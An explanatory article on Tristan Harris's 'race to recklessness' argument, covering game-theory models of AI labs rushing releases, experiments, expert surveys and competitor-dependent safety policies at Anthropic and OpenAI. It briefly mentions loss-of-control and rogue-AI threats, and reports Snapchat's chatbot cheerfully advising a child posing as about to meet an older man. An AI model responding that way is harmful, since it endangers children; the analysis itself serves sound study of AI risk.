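# "Race to recklessness": Tristan Harris on competition and the speed of AI deployment

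## What does Tristan Harris mean by a "race to recklessness"?

"Race to recklessness" is Tristan Harris's phrase for competition that makes companies release artificial intelligence faster than they can make it safe. Harris, a technology ethicist, has used it since March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The phrase originally referred to deployment, which means putting an AI system into public or commercial use, as distinct from researching or training it. Harris has since applied the same reasoning to the larger race to build AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

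Harris campaigned against social media before turning to AI. In The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes* (2025), a podcast interview, Harris described selling a start-up to Google and then writing a slide deck of more than 130 pages on Google's moral responsibility for how it shaped people's attention. The deck spread through the company, and Google made Harris a design ethicist. In 2018 Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology to warn technology leaders and policymakers about the harms of social media. Another co-founder, Aza Raskin, is a designer best known, according to Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan's *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, for inventing the "infinite scroll" that keeps a feed from ending. Both appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary.

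The phrase first reached a wide audience on 22 March 2023, when NBC Nightly News broadcast Lester Holt's interview with the pair, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences, tech experts warn*. Harris compared the launch of ChatGPT to a starting gun. Other companies concluded that they would lose to Microsoft, which was building OpenAI's technology into its own products, if they did not deploy too. "The race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness," Harris said, because companies "can't deploy it that quickly and also get it right."

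Harris claims both that rivals set the pace of release and that this pace leaves too little time to find out what a system will do. Recklessness here means carelessness about a known danger and does not require bad intentions. When Holt asked whether a chief executive could just pause, Harris agreed that it was unrealistic to ask this of one company alone. Microsoft told NBC that it was important to make AI tools available "with guardrails", and Google pointed to its testing and ethics reviews. Both companies responded to the charge of carelessness, but neither addressed whether its competitors were setting its schedule.

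### The argument of "The AI Dilemma"

Harris and Raskin had laid out the reasoning two weeks earlier, in a talk dated 9 March 2023. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, a later account of the talk's influence, reports that it has had 3.6 million views. Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026 that the talk began with phone calls in January 2023 from people inside AI labs. They said that a big jump in capability was coming, that the arms race was out of control, and that somebody had to wake up Washington and the public. Harris and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people, turned what they learned into slides, and presented them in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

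Harris and Raskin, in *The AI Dilemma*, start from three rules of technology:

1. Whoever invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibility. Nobody needed a legal right to be forgotten, for example, until computers could remember people forever.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, and no single player can stop it.

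The last rule is a version of the older idea of a race to the bottom, in which competitors each lower a standard to keep up. It is rather sweeping, given that the talk supports it mostly with one case, social media. Harris and Raskin also give an example of a race that coordination restrained, the one for nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them, partly thanks to treaties and institutions that people had to invent.

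Harris and Raskin call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because software that learns what keeps a person scrolling is a simple AI. The companies competed for attention, and attention went to whoever appealed to the most basic impulses, a contest Harris and Raskin call the "race to the bottom of the brain stem". They blame it for addiction, polarisation, shortened attention spans and a weakened democracy, but say nobody intended these harms. Engineers were trying to maximise engagement, which sounded harmless. By the time the damage was plain, news organisations, election campaigns and teenagers' friendships all depended on the platforms, and regulation had become very hard. Harris and Raskin call this entanglement. They care so much about the speed of deployment because they think a fast rollout uses up the short period before a society comes to depend on a technology.

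Harris and Raskin call chatbots the "second contact" and expect a "race to intimacy", won by the company whose chatbot becomes the closest relationship in a user's life. Companies in this race want to reach as many people as they can before their rivals do. To show the pace, Harris and Raskin note that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram took two and a half years, and ChatGPT took two months. Meanwhile, Microsoft was adding its AI-assisted Bing to the Windows 11 taskbar.

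Their most memorable example is Snapchat, which had just put a ChatGPT-based assistant called My AI at the top of users' chat lists. One of the speakers tested it by posing as a child about to turn 13 who had met a man 18 years older and was going away with him, and who might have sex with him. The chatbot responded enthusiastically. It mentioned safe sex and waiting until ready, but it also offered ideas for setting the mood, and it never warned the child or suggested telling anyone.

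A single conversation is enough to show that an unsafe product had reached children, since this is about the most obvious case a safeguard should catch. It is weaker evidence of a race. Harris and Raskin say that Snapchat acted because "if they don't do it, they lose", but this is their interpretation of the company's motives, and they cite nothing from inside Snapchat to support it. A company with no rivals might also have released a badly tested chatbot.

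They made a fairly narrow request, to "selectively slow down the public deployment" of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, while research continued. They compared public release to testing nuclear weapons above ground, which governments agreed to stop without giving up the weapons. They also wanted to reverse the burden of proof. An airline does not board passengers onto an untested aircraft and wait for someone to show that it is dangerous, and they argued that AI makers should likewise have to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

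They answered the worry that a slower America would lose to China by arguing that careless deployment would itself make America lose, because it weakens the society that does it. They added that the Chinese government did not trust language models enough to release them to its own public, and that Chinese developers mostly followed American work, with the help of openly released models. This second part of the reply has held up poorly. By 2025, DLD's *Why Tristan Harris Fears a “Race to Recklessness” in AI* included DeepSeek and Alibaba alongside Google and Anthropic in a list of companies racing to update their models.

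### The claim about half of AI researchers

The talk opens with the statistic that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct from an inability to control AI. This statistic has spread more widely than the three rules, and the Center put it first among the takeaways on its podcast page for the talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). Raskin usually follows it by asking whether you would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard.

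The wording matters a good deal because a researcher could easily give 10% to a broad question about extremely bad outcomes and much less to a narrow one about extinction through loss of control. On NBC, Holt introduced the same point by saying that nearly half of the researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome "like human extinction". That version gives extinction as an example and doesn't mention how it would happen. In the talk, extinction is the only outcome and loss of control is the cause.

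The claim about "half of AI researchers" is also a generalization from a survey. Neither the edited transcript of the talk nor the Center's page names the survey or gives the number of respondents, so an audience couldn't tell whether the figure stood for thousands of researchers or a small group. The share among respondents is a good guide to the whole field only if the people who didn't answer think much the same.

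The aeroplane comparison is a further problem, because aircraft engineers would be judging a machine they had designed and tested, whereas the researchers were guessing about future systems that nobody had built. Their answers are decent evidence that serious worry was common among the people surveyed, but poor evidence of how large the danger is. Raskin seems to have been aware of this, answering "I don't know!" when Holt asked for a personal view of the odds. The figure also has little to do with competition, since someone can fear losing control of AI while thinking that a lone, unhurried developer would run the same risk. The survey makes a race to recklessness more worrying, but the claim that rivalry is to blame needs other support.

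### From releasing chatbots to building general intelligence

In the 2023 talk, Harris and Raskin focused on a handful of companies pushing chatbots out to the public. They said they had not come to discuss an "AGI apocalypse", though they called that concern real. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work.

Harris was still talking about release at the 2025 DLD conference in Munich, where he described a race to roll the technology out "by taking many shortcuts" and said it was "like a race to recklessness". He also said that a thousand times more money was going into making AI powerful than into making it safe or defending society. The earlier talk had put the gap at 30 to 1, but that ratio compared numbers of researchers rather than money, so the two figures can't be read as a trend.

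By the end of that year Harris was giving a different account of what the companies were racing for. The political analyst Ian Bremmer interviewed him for public television in GZERO World's *The Dangers of Unchecked AI* (2025), broadcast on 26 December. In the longer podcast version, GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, Harris said that profit was only part of the explanation and that the real incentive was to reach AGI first. Bremmer objected that this was a very distant goal for companies worried about their next round of funding. Harris answered by describing a flywheel. A company releases an impressive model, which attracts users. The model and its users attract investment, which pays for computing power and the best engineers, while usage supplies training data. All of this goes into the next model, and the cycle repeats.

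This is a better argument than the one on NBC because it connects the two races. In this version, a hurried chatbot release is how a company funds its next step towards the prize, rather than the prize itself. The argument also explains why a company that worked only on, say, factory efficiency would fall behind and lose its investors.

Harris went further on The Diary Of A CEO in November 2025, saying that the companies were racing to automate AI research so that AI could improve AI, and "not racing to provide a chatbot to users." He said this was why they all wanted models that were good at programming. He argued that leaders who believe the winner takes everything will regard job losses or security risks as small next to the danger that someone with worse values gets there first. As evidence, he cited public sources, such as the companies' mission statements, and private conversations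 with friends at the top of the labs. His claim about what executives fear rests mostly on those conversations, which outsiders cannot check.

The Center's language changed too. Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025) described frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, pouring hundreds of billions of dollars into ever more powerful systems. When Harris spoke to The Great Simplification the following March, he included countries in the race and described the danger as an "uncontrollable AI that goes rogue". In September 2026 the phrase, first used about chatbots on a taskbar, became the title of a programme about threats to humanity, FOX News Radio's *A Race To Recklessness?* (2026). It carried a full interview with Harris, recorded after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning of catastrophe and before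 Anthropic's chief executive called for a collective slowdown.

### What Harris wants done

The original request to slow public deployment while research continues does not fit well with the wider claim. Slowing deployment makes sense if the danger is what chatbots do to their users. It would also slow the flywheel somewhat, since fewer releases mean fewer users and less money. But it would do little about a well-funded lab that automates its own research privately and releases nothing until it has finished.

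Harris's proposals have expanded to address this, but only partly. They have always included liability, a legal duty to pay for harm that one's product causes. In 2023 Harris and Raskin compared the maker of a model to a parent whose child breaks something in a supermarket. In Munich Harris compared AI developers to builders, who take more care when they are held responsible for a collapse. Talking to Bremmer, he called for liability and said he preferred using AI in manufacturing, medicine and particular sciences to releasing it broadly to the public.

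The fullest version is "The AI Roadmap", a report that the Center's policy team published in 2026. It sets out seven principles for building, deploying and governing AI, and proposes changes in norms, laws and product design for each. In *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, the Center's podcast episode about the report, the policy analyst Pete Furlong said these changes should reinforce one another, with changed norms building public demand for laws, laws creating accountability that pushes companies towards safer design, and safer products shaping what people expect.

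In that episode, Harris mostly explained why laws are needed. In 2023 the plan had been to bring the companies together to negotiate, on the model of the nuclear test ban. Now Harris wanted legislation that binds every company at once, so that none of them can say it will lose to a competitor that carries on. Harris also wanted a mass movement of voters and customers to get it passed. One suggested law, named after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would ban companies from putting AI into sensitive infrastructure unless someone can verify that it is controllable. That law would still address deployment rather than the race to AGI itself. For that race, Harris told The Great Simplification, countries would have to agree on "clear red lines" against losing control, which is much harder to negotiate than a slower product launch.

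## How would competition lead a company to release AI before it is safe?

A company with a working model and no rivals has fairly good reasons to finish testing it. Customers prefer safe products, lawsuits are expensive, and nobody will take the market while the company waits. Harris argues that the company has less reason to wait once a competitor has a similar model nearly ready, because the competitor could take the market first.

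The argument predates Harris's phrase. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set it out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They start with the disadvantages of being careful. Testing a system and studying its social effects take money and staff. A safer product may perform worse, as a self-driving car with a speed limit does, and a careful company will refuse to build some lucrative products. Most importantly, care takes time, and delay hurts a company more when a competitor might release first. A company that releases early gains a first-mover advantage, because it wins customers who will later find it a nuisance to switch and can more easily secure scarce chips, data and researchers.

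Askell and colleagues admit that this advantage may not exist. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, watch what customers want and find out what regulators will demand. Some studies of other industries find that latecomers often do better. If the same is true of AI, companies gain little from speed and the argument is much weaker. It does not depend on the race ever ending, though, because a company that has to stay ahead year after year also has a reason to hurry, especially if its rivals are close.

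Much of the harm falls on outsiders. A faulty brake can kill a pedestrian, and biased software for deciding who gets bail hurts defendants rather than the court that bought it. Economists call such harm an externality, and a company that doesn't have to pay for it will spend too little on preventing it, even if it has no competitors. Competition adds a problem of trust. Every company might prefer that all of them test properly, but one that waits alone loses the market and still has to live with whatever its rivals release.

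### A worked example

In an invented example, two labs are about to release competing systems, and each must choose whether to test fully or rush. The winner gets a prize of 100. If both labs make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a lab that rushes alone wins 90% of the time. The winner's release leads to disaster 2% of the time if it was fully tested and 20% of the time if it was rushed. In a disaster, each lab loses 100, whichever lab caused it, and the winner still keeps the prize.

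If both labs test, each expects 50 from the prize minus 2 for the risk of disaster, or 48. If both rush, each expects 50 minus 20, or 30. If only one rushes, the overall chance of disaster is 18.2% (90% of 20%, plus 10% of 2%). The lab that rushed expects 90 minus 18.2, or 71.8, and the other expects 10 minus 18.2, or -8.2.

| A lab's own payoff | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 48 | −8.2 |
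| Lab rushes | 71.8 | 30 |

A lab does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It expects 71.8 instead of 48 if the rival tests, and 30 instead of −8.2 if the rival rushes. So both labs rush and get 30 each, though they would get 48 each if both tested. Game theorists call this kind of collective action problem a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the labs rush only because they are rivals, since a single lab that was sure of the prize would expect 98 from testing and 80 from rushing, and so would test.

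A lab does better by rushing whether its rival is careful or rushing. In both cases, rushing raises its chance of winning by 40 percentage points, which adds 40 to its expected payoff. Against a careful rival, rushing also raises the chance of disaster from 2% to 18.2%, which reduces the payoff by 16.2. Against a rival that is already rushing, the chance of disaster rises only from 18.2% to 20%, which reduces the payoff by 1.8. A lab that expects its rival to rush therefore has almost no selfish reason to be careful, because most of the danger is already there.

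The public's losses don't appear in the table. A disaster could cost outsiders 100 or 100,000 and the labs would make the same choices.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) takes this reasoning further by comparing a player's expected payoff from deploying AGI first with its expected payoff if a rival does. Both include the same expected loss from global ruin, so that loss cancels out, and the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe does not discourage deployment. This result assumes that the rival would deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. In the example above, waiting lowers the risk a little, so a big enough disaster would deter both labs. But each lab's loss from a disaster would have to rise from 100 to about 250 before they could settle on testing, and to about 2,200 before either would test against a rival that was rushing.

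### Making the winner pay

Now suppose the law makes the winning lab pay a further sum, F, if its release causes a disaster. Unlike the shared loss, this liability falls only on the lab responsible.

If its rival is careful, a lab that rushes raises its chance of having to pay F from 1% to 18%. The advantage of rushing was 23.8 (71.8 minus 48), so F must be about 140 for the 17-point increase to cancel it. If the rival rushes, rushing raises the lab's chance of paying from 0.2% to 10%, and the advantage is 38.2, so F must be about 390.

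- Below about 140, rushing still wins whatever the rival does.
- Between about 140 and 390, each lab does best by copying the other, so both testing and both rushing are stable.
- Above about 390, testing is always better.

The outcome depends on trust only when the penalty, F, is in the middle range. If F is 200, a lab should test only if it thinks its rival is at least 65% likely to test as well. At 300, a 24% chance is enough. Above 390, the labs test without any agreement. Harris's third rule, that a race without coordination ends in tragedy, therefore holds here only when the penalty is below that level.

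Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a less artificial setting. Two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. Contrary to Tan's result, a shared catastrophe can deter these firms, because a firm that pauses can rely on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. Deterrence therefore depends on whether a company thinks its restraint could change what the other does.

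### Why drug makers don't race this way

Drug companies also gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that this is because established industries have to bear more of the cost of their failures. Regulators, courts, industry bodies and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

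The same explanation applies to aircraft. Passengers can't inspect flight software any more than users can inspect a neural network, so they can't directly reward the safer manufacturer. They depend on a regulator, which must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and on the ruinous losses the manufacturer would face after a crash.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the numbers in the table. Cooperation gets easier if the 48 or the −8.2 goes up, or if the 71.8 or the 30 goes down. Liability lowers the last two. Regulation can also lower them through fines, or it can ban untested releases. Under a ban, each lab would get 48 instead of 30, so a self-interested lab could sincerely ask for one.

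Tan suggests combining liability with requiring the winner to share the prize. In the worked example, giving the loser 30 of the 100 would be just enough to make testing stable, even without liability.

These remedies are harder to apply to AI than to drugs. A penalty of 390 is nearly four times the prize, but a lab that would go bankrupt after paying 100 isn't deterred by the rest. Askell and colleagues make the same point about catastrophes, which may cause more harm than a company or its insurer could cover. Regulation is also difficult, because even developers can't measure a system's risks well, and a company may move abroad to escape a strict national rule. Liability therefore looks best suited to harms like Snapchat's chatbot advice, which are serious but small enough for a company to pay for. Preventing the disasters that Harris now worries about most has to depend more on rules that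 apply before release.

### More labs, and labs that know more

The worked example has only two labs, and they are equally capable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, allows more than two teams and lets their capabilities differ. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

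Teams also differ from the two labs in how they feel about losing. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity (e), which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If a team doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, cutting its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that is more than 1. More teams therefore means less safety, because a team with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does and so risks little by cutting safety. Safety also falls when enmity (e) is high, or when skill counts for little compared with risk-taking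 (low μ).

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, so that capability can count for up to twice as much as safety:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The column for two teams shows the model's most surprising result, that information about the teams' capabilities can be dangerous. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks to make up the difference. Players in a laboratory race also took more risks when they were behind, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In the model, if everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins and can take precautions in proportion to its lead, so it takes hardly any when the second team is close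 behind.

Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak team is then less likely to win. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge, except in races where small leads are highly decisive. Fudenberg and Koh also favour openness, since a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. I think the findings on information differ mostly because Armstrong's teams choose once and never get to react. Real companies watch each other for years, so the case for keeping them ignorant is rather weak.

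### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

In the Chicago model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm has limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first, but unsafe AGI might be a catastrophe for everyone. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

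Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." For the same reason, a firm loses little by rushing when its rival is already rushing.

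The critical number also matters for policy. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but with few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. In that case, restricting computing power could make the outcome less safe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful that one company can slow its competitors down by convincingly committing to a slower, safer approach. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. In Gan's illustrative calculation, three racing labs each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops this work, its rivals cut their share only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three labs were limited to the same low level, it would fall to 6%.

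Gan also tries to separate two causes of racing. One is competition for the prize, and the other is an externality, in that each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. On average, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing, but only 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. I wouldn't put much weight on either figure, because Gan set the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed speed of research. It's still useful to see that neither cause alone is enough to produce racing that fast.

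The calculation suggests that rules requiring more testing would make labs race harder. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would therefore fall only to 54%. With a common limit on speed as well, it would be about 4%. For this reason, Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow them down. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

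### Races to the bottom, arms races and Moloch

Harris and all of these models describe a race to the bottom. That older term is broader, since it also covers countries competing by lowering taxes and factories competing by polluting more, so it leaves open which standard is falling and what pushes it down. Competition that hurts all the competitors isn't always bad for the public. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war leaves companies worse off in much the same way, but their customers benefit. A race on safety is different because people outside the companies lose too.

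An arms race is usually a contest between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term for rivalry between the United States and China, and warns of being overtaken, of war, and of losing control of AI. Only the last of these closely resembles what Harris first described. In an ordinary arms race, each side fears the other's weapons, while a company in a race to recklessness fears losing its customers and is itself a source of the danger. When Harris includes countries in the race, as in the more recent interviews, liability no longer solves the whole problem, because nobody can easily impose F on two governments as a government can on two companies.

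Liv Boeree, a science communicator and former professional poker player, calls traps of this kind "Moloch", after the biblical god to whom people sacrificed their children. One of her examples is the beauty filter. Each person who uses one looks better than the competition, until everybody uses them and feels worse. Moloch covers any contest in which people sacrifice something they value to win, so it is even broader than a race to the bottom. It also implies that the structure of the contest is more to blame than the people competing in it.

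Harris's phrase adds that standards fall through the speed of release, which suggests slowing releases down. "Recklessness" also implies fault, which is a bit hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, in which each lab is only making its best available choice. Some critics think that such game theory lets executives off too lightly. But the payoffs in the table include only what the labs care about, and executives have some say in that, so a company under competitive pressure can still be at fault for giving so little weight to the harm to others.

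Harris doesn't say how much risk is reckless, or how much slower a release would have to be to count as responsible, so it is hard to tell whether a company is reckless or merely quick. In the worked example, a 20% chance of disaster is plainly reckless, but the careful labs accept a 2% chance, which would be shocking for a drug or an airliner.

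## What evidence is there that rivalry makes AI less safe?

The formal models show that rivalry can make an AI lab careless under certain payoffs. A direct experiment would compare how carefully the same lab tested its systems with and without a close competitor, but nobody can run one on real companies. The evidence comes instead from a laboratory game, a survey of experts and the companies' own conduct, and in nearly all of it something besides competition could explain the result.

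### A race between strangers for £2

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, reports the closest thing to a direct test of whether rivalry makes AI development less safe. Two researchers recruited 471 people through a website for paid online studies, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing an anonymous stranger for "technological supremacy" and chose safe or unsafe development in every round.

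A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

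The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers varied only this maximum between groups.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to unsafe choices. Neither prediction held.

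| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The 10% group did take more risks, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group after seeing how people played, and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference in risk-taking is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

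The rules may explain why the maximum mattered so little. If a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. A player can therefore gain by being slightly less careful than the rival, but if both choose unsafe development every time, they expect only about 7 points each.

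After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players copied each other. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice roughly doubled if the rival had just made one, which would raise a 50% chance to about 67%. In a second analysis, which gave each pair of players its own baseline, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs in which both players were reckless throughout.

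The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round, the effect is smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

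The experiment also can't isolate the effect of competition, because every player had a rival. Without a group that developed alone, it can't show how many of the unsafe choices were due to the race and how many to the better pay in each round, as the researchers acknowledge. The game also left out harm to outsiders, which is central to Harris's argument, since a setback hurt only the winner. Real companies face regulators, have reputations and far more than £2 at stake, and can talk to each other. As in Harris's picture of a starting gun, players seemed to respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks too, even when they would suffer the consequences themselves. That behavior might carry over to real companies.

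### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, from September to November 2025. In this method, people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks as the most severe risk, each scoring 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical and cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to about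 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. One expert thought developers could reduce the competitive pressure fairly easily, for instance by jointly owning an insurance company and policing each other through it.

These numbers are judgements, not measurements. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and only 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. When the whole panel chose its top three concerns, competition was not among the five most common answers. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company, so few could have seen a rushed release from the inside.

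The wording of the question is a bigger difficulty. It defined competitive dynamics as a race "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so it already assumed a link between rivalry and unsafe releases. The study indicates how much harm specialists expect from such a race, but it can't separate competition from weak regulation or bad management as the cause. One expert reasoned by analogy with the car and chemical industries, which the expert believed had knowingly sold harmful products. Someone who thought first of drug makers might have given a lower number.

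### Promises that depend on competitors

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, but the company no longer commits to doing all of it alone. Anthropic blames a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic, one of the companies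 in the race, is now making nearly the same argument that Harris made on NBC in 2023.

An appendix sets out how Anthropic's behaviour would depend on its rivals. The commitments cover models that could greatly speed up work such as AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
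- If every competitor with such a model can show the same, Anthropic will match their precautions, and will delay if it has to.
- If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The policy includes no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case that worries Harris. It resembles the middle range of the worked example, where each lab does best by copying the other.

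This is the strongest documentary evidence for the claim, because a company has put in writing that it would take fewer precautions if its competitors did. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of competition. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the third reason, it cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. A company with no competitors would also have ambiguous test results and difficulty protecting its models from those states.

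Outside accounts put more weight on rivalry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported a company statement that cited both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the story but wasn't wrong. However, a company that wants to drop an inconvenient promise has an incentive to blame its rivals.

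The change is also limited as evidence. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was preparing for pressure, not reporting a safeguard it had already sacrificed. In an update that April, Anthropic (2026) said it could still pause whenever it thought best. But any company can do that, and the old promise was meant to take away some of that discretion.

OpenAI had written a similar exception into its own rules ten months earlier. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, which governs severe risks, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has done this. It may then relax its safeguards in that area only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk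 of severe harm, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

The last condition requires little if a rival has almost no safeguards, since OpenAI could then drop most of its own and still be the more protective of the two. The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet than it sounds, because a second dangerous model adds less danger once the first is available to everyone. Two labs that both followed this rule wouldn't start lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third lab without such a rule could lead both to lower theirs.

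The clause comes closer than most of the evidence to isolating the effect of competition, because only a rival's conduct can trigger it. But it is a plan, and it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard because of a rival. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic's history also offers some evidence that rivals copy good behaviour. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies later added filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. It calls this a "race to the top". The prospect of regulation may have influenced these companies more than rivalry did, and a company gives up much less by adopting a framework than by delaying a product because of one.

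### Shorter tests

Harris originally complained about the time between building a system and releasing it. The best-known report on that subject also dates from April 2025, when the *Financial Times* wrote that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangers, after allowing months for earlier ones. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

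Both explanations predict shorter tests, so the length of the tests doesn't show which is right. It would help to know which dangers the longer tests had caught late, and whether the shorter ones still caught them. Without that, the report is good evidence that testing became quicker and that some people involved thought it was too quick. It is weaker evidence that competitors were the reason, since it relies on insiders' views of their managers' motives.

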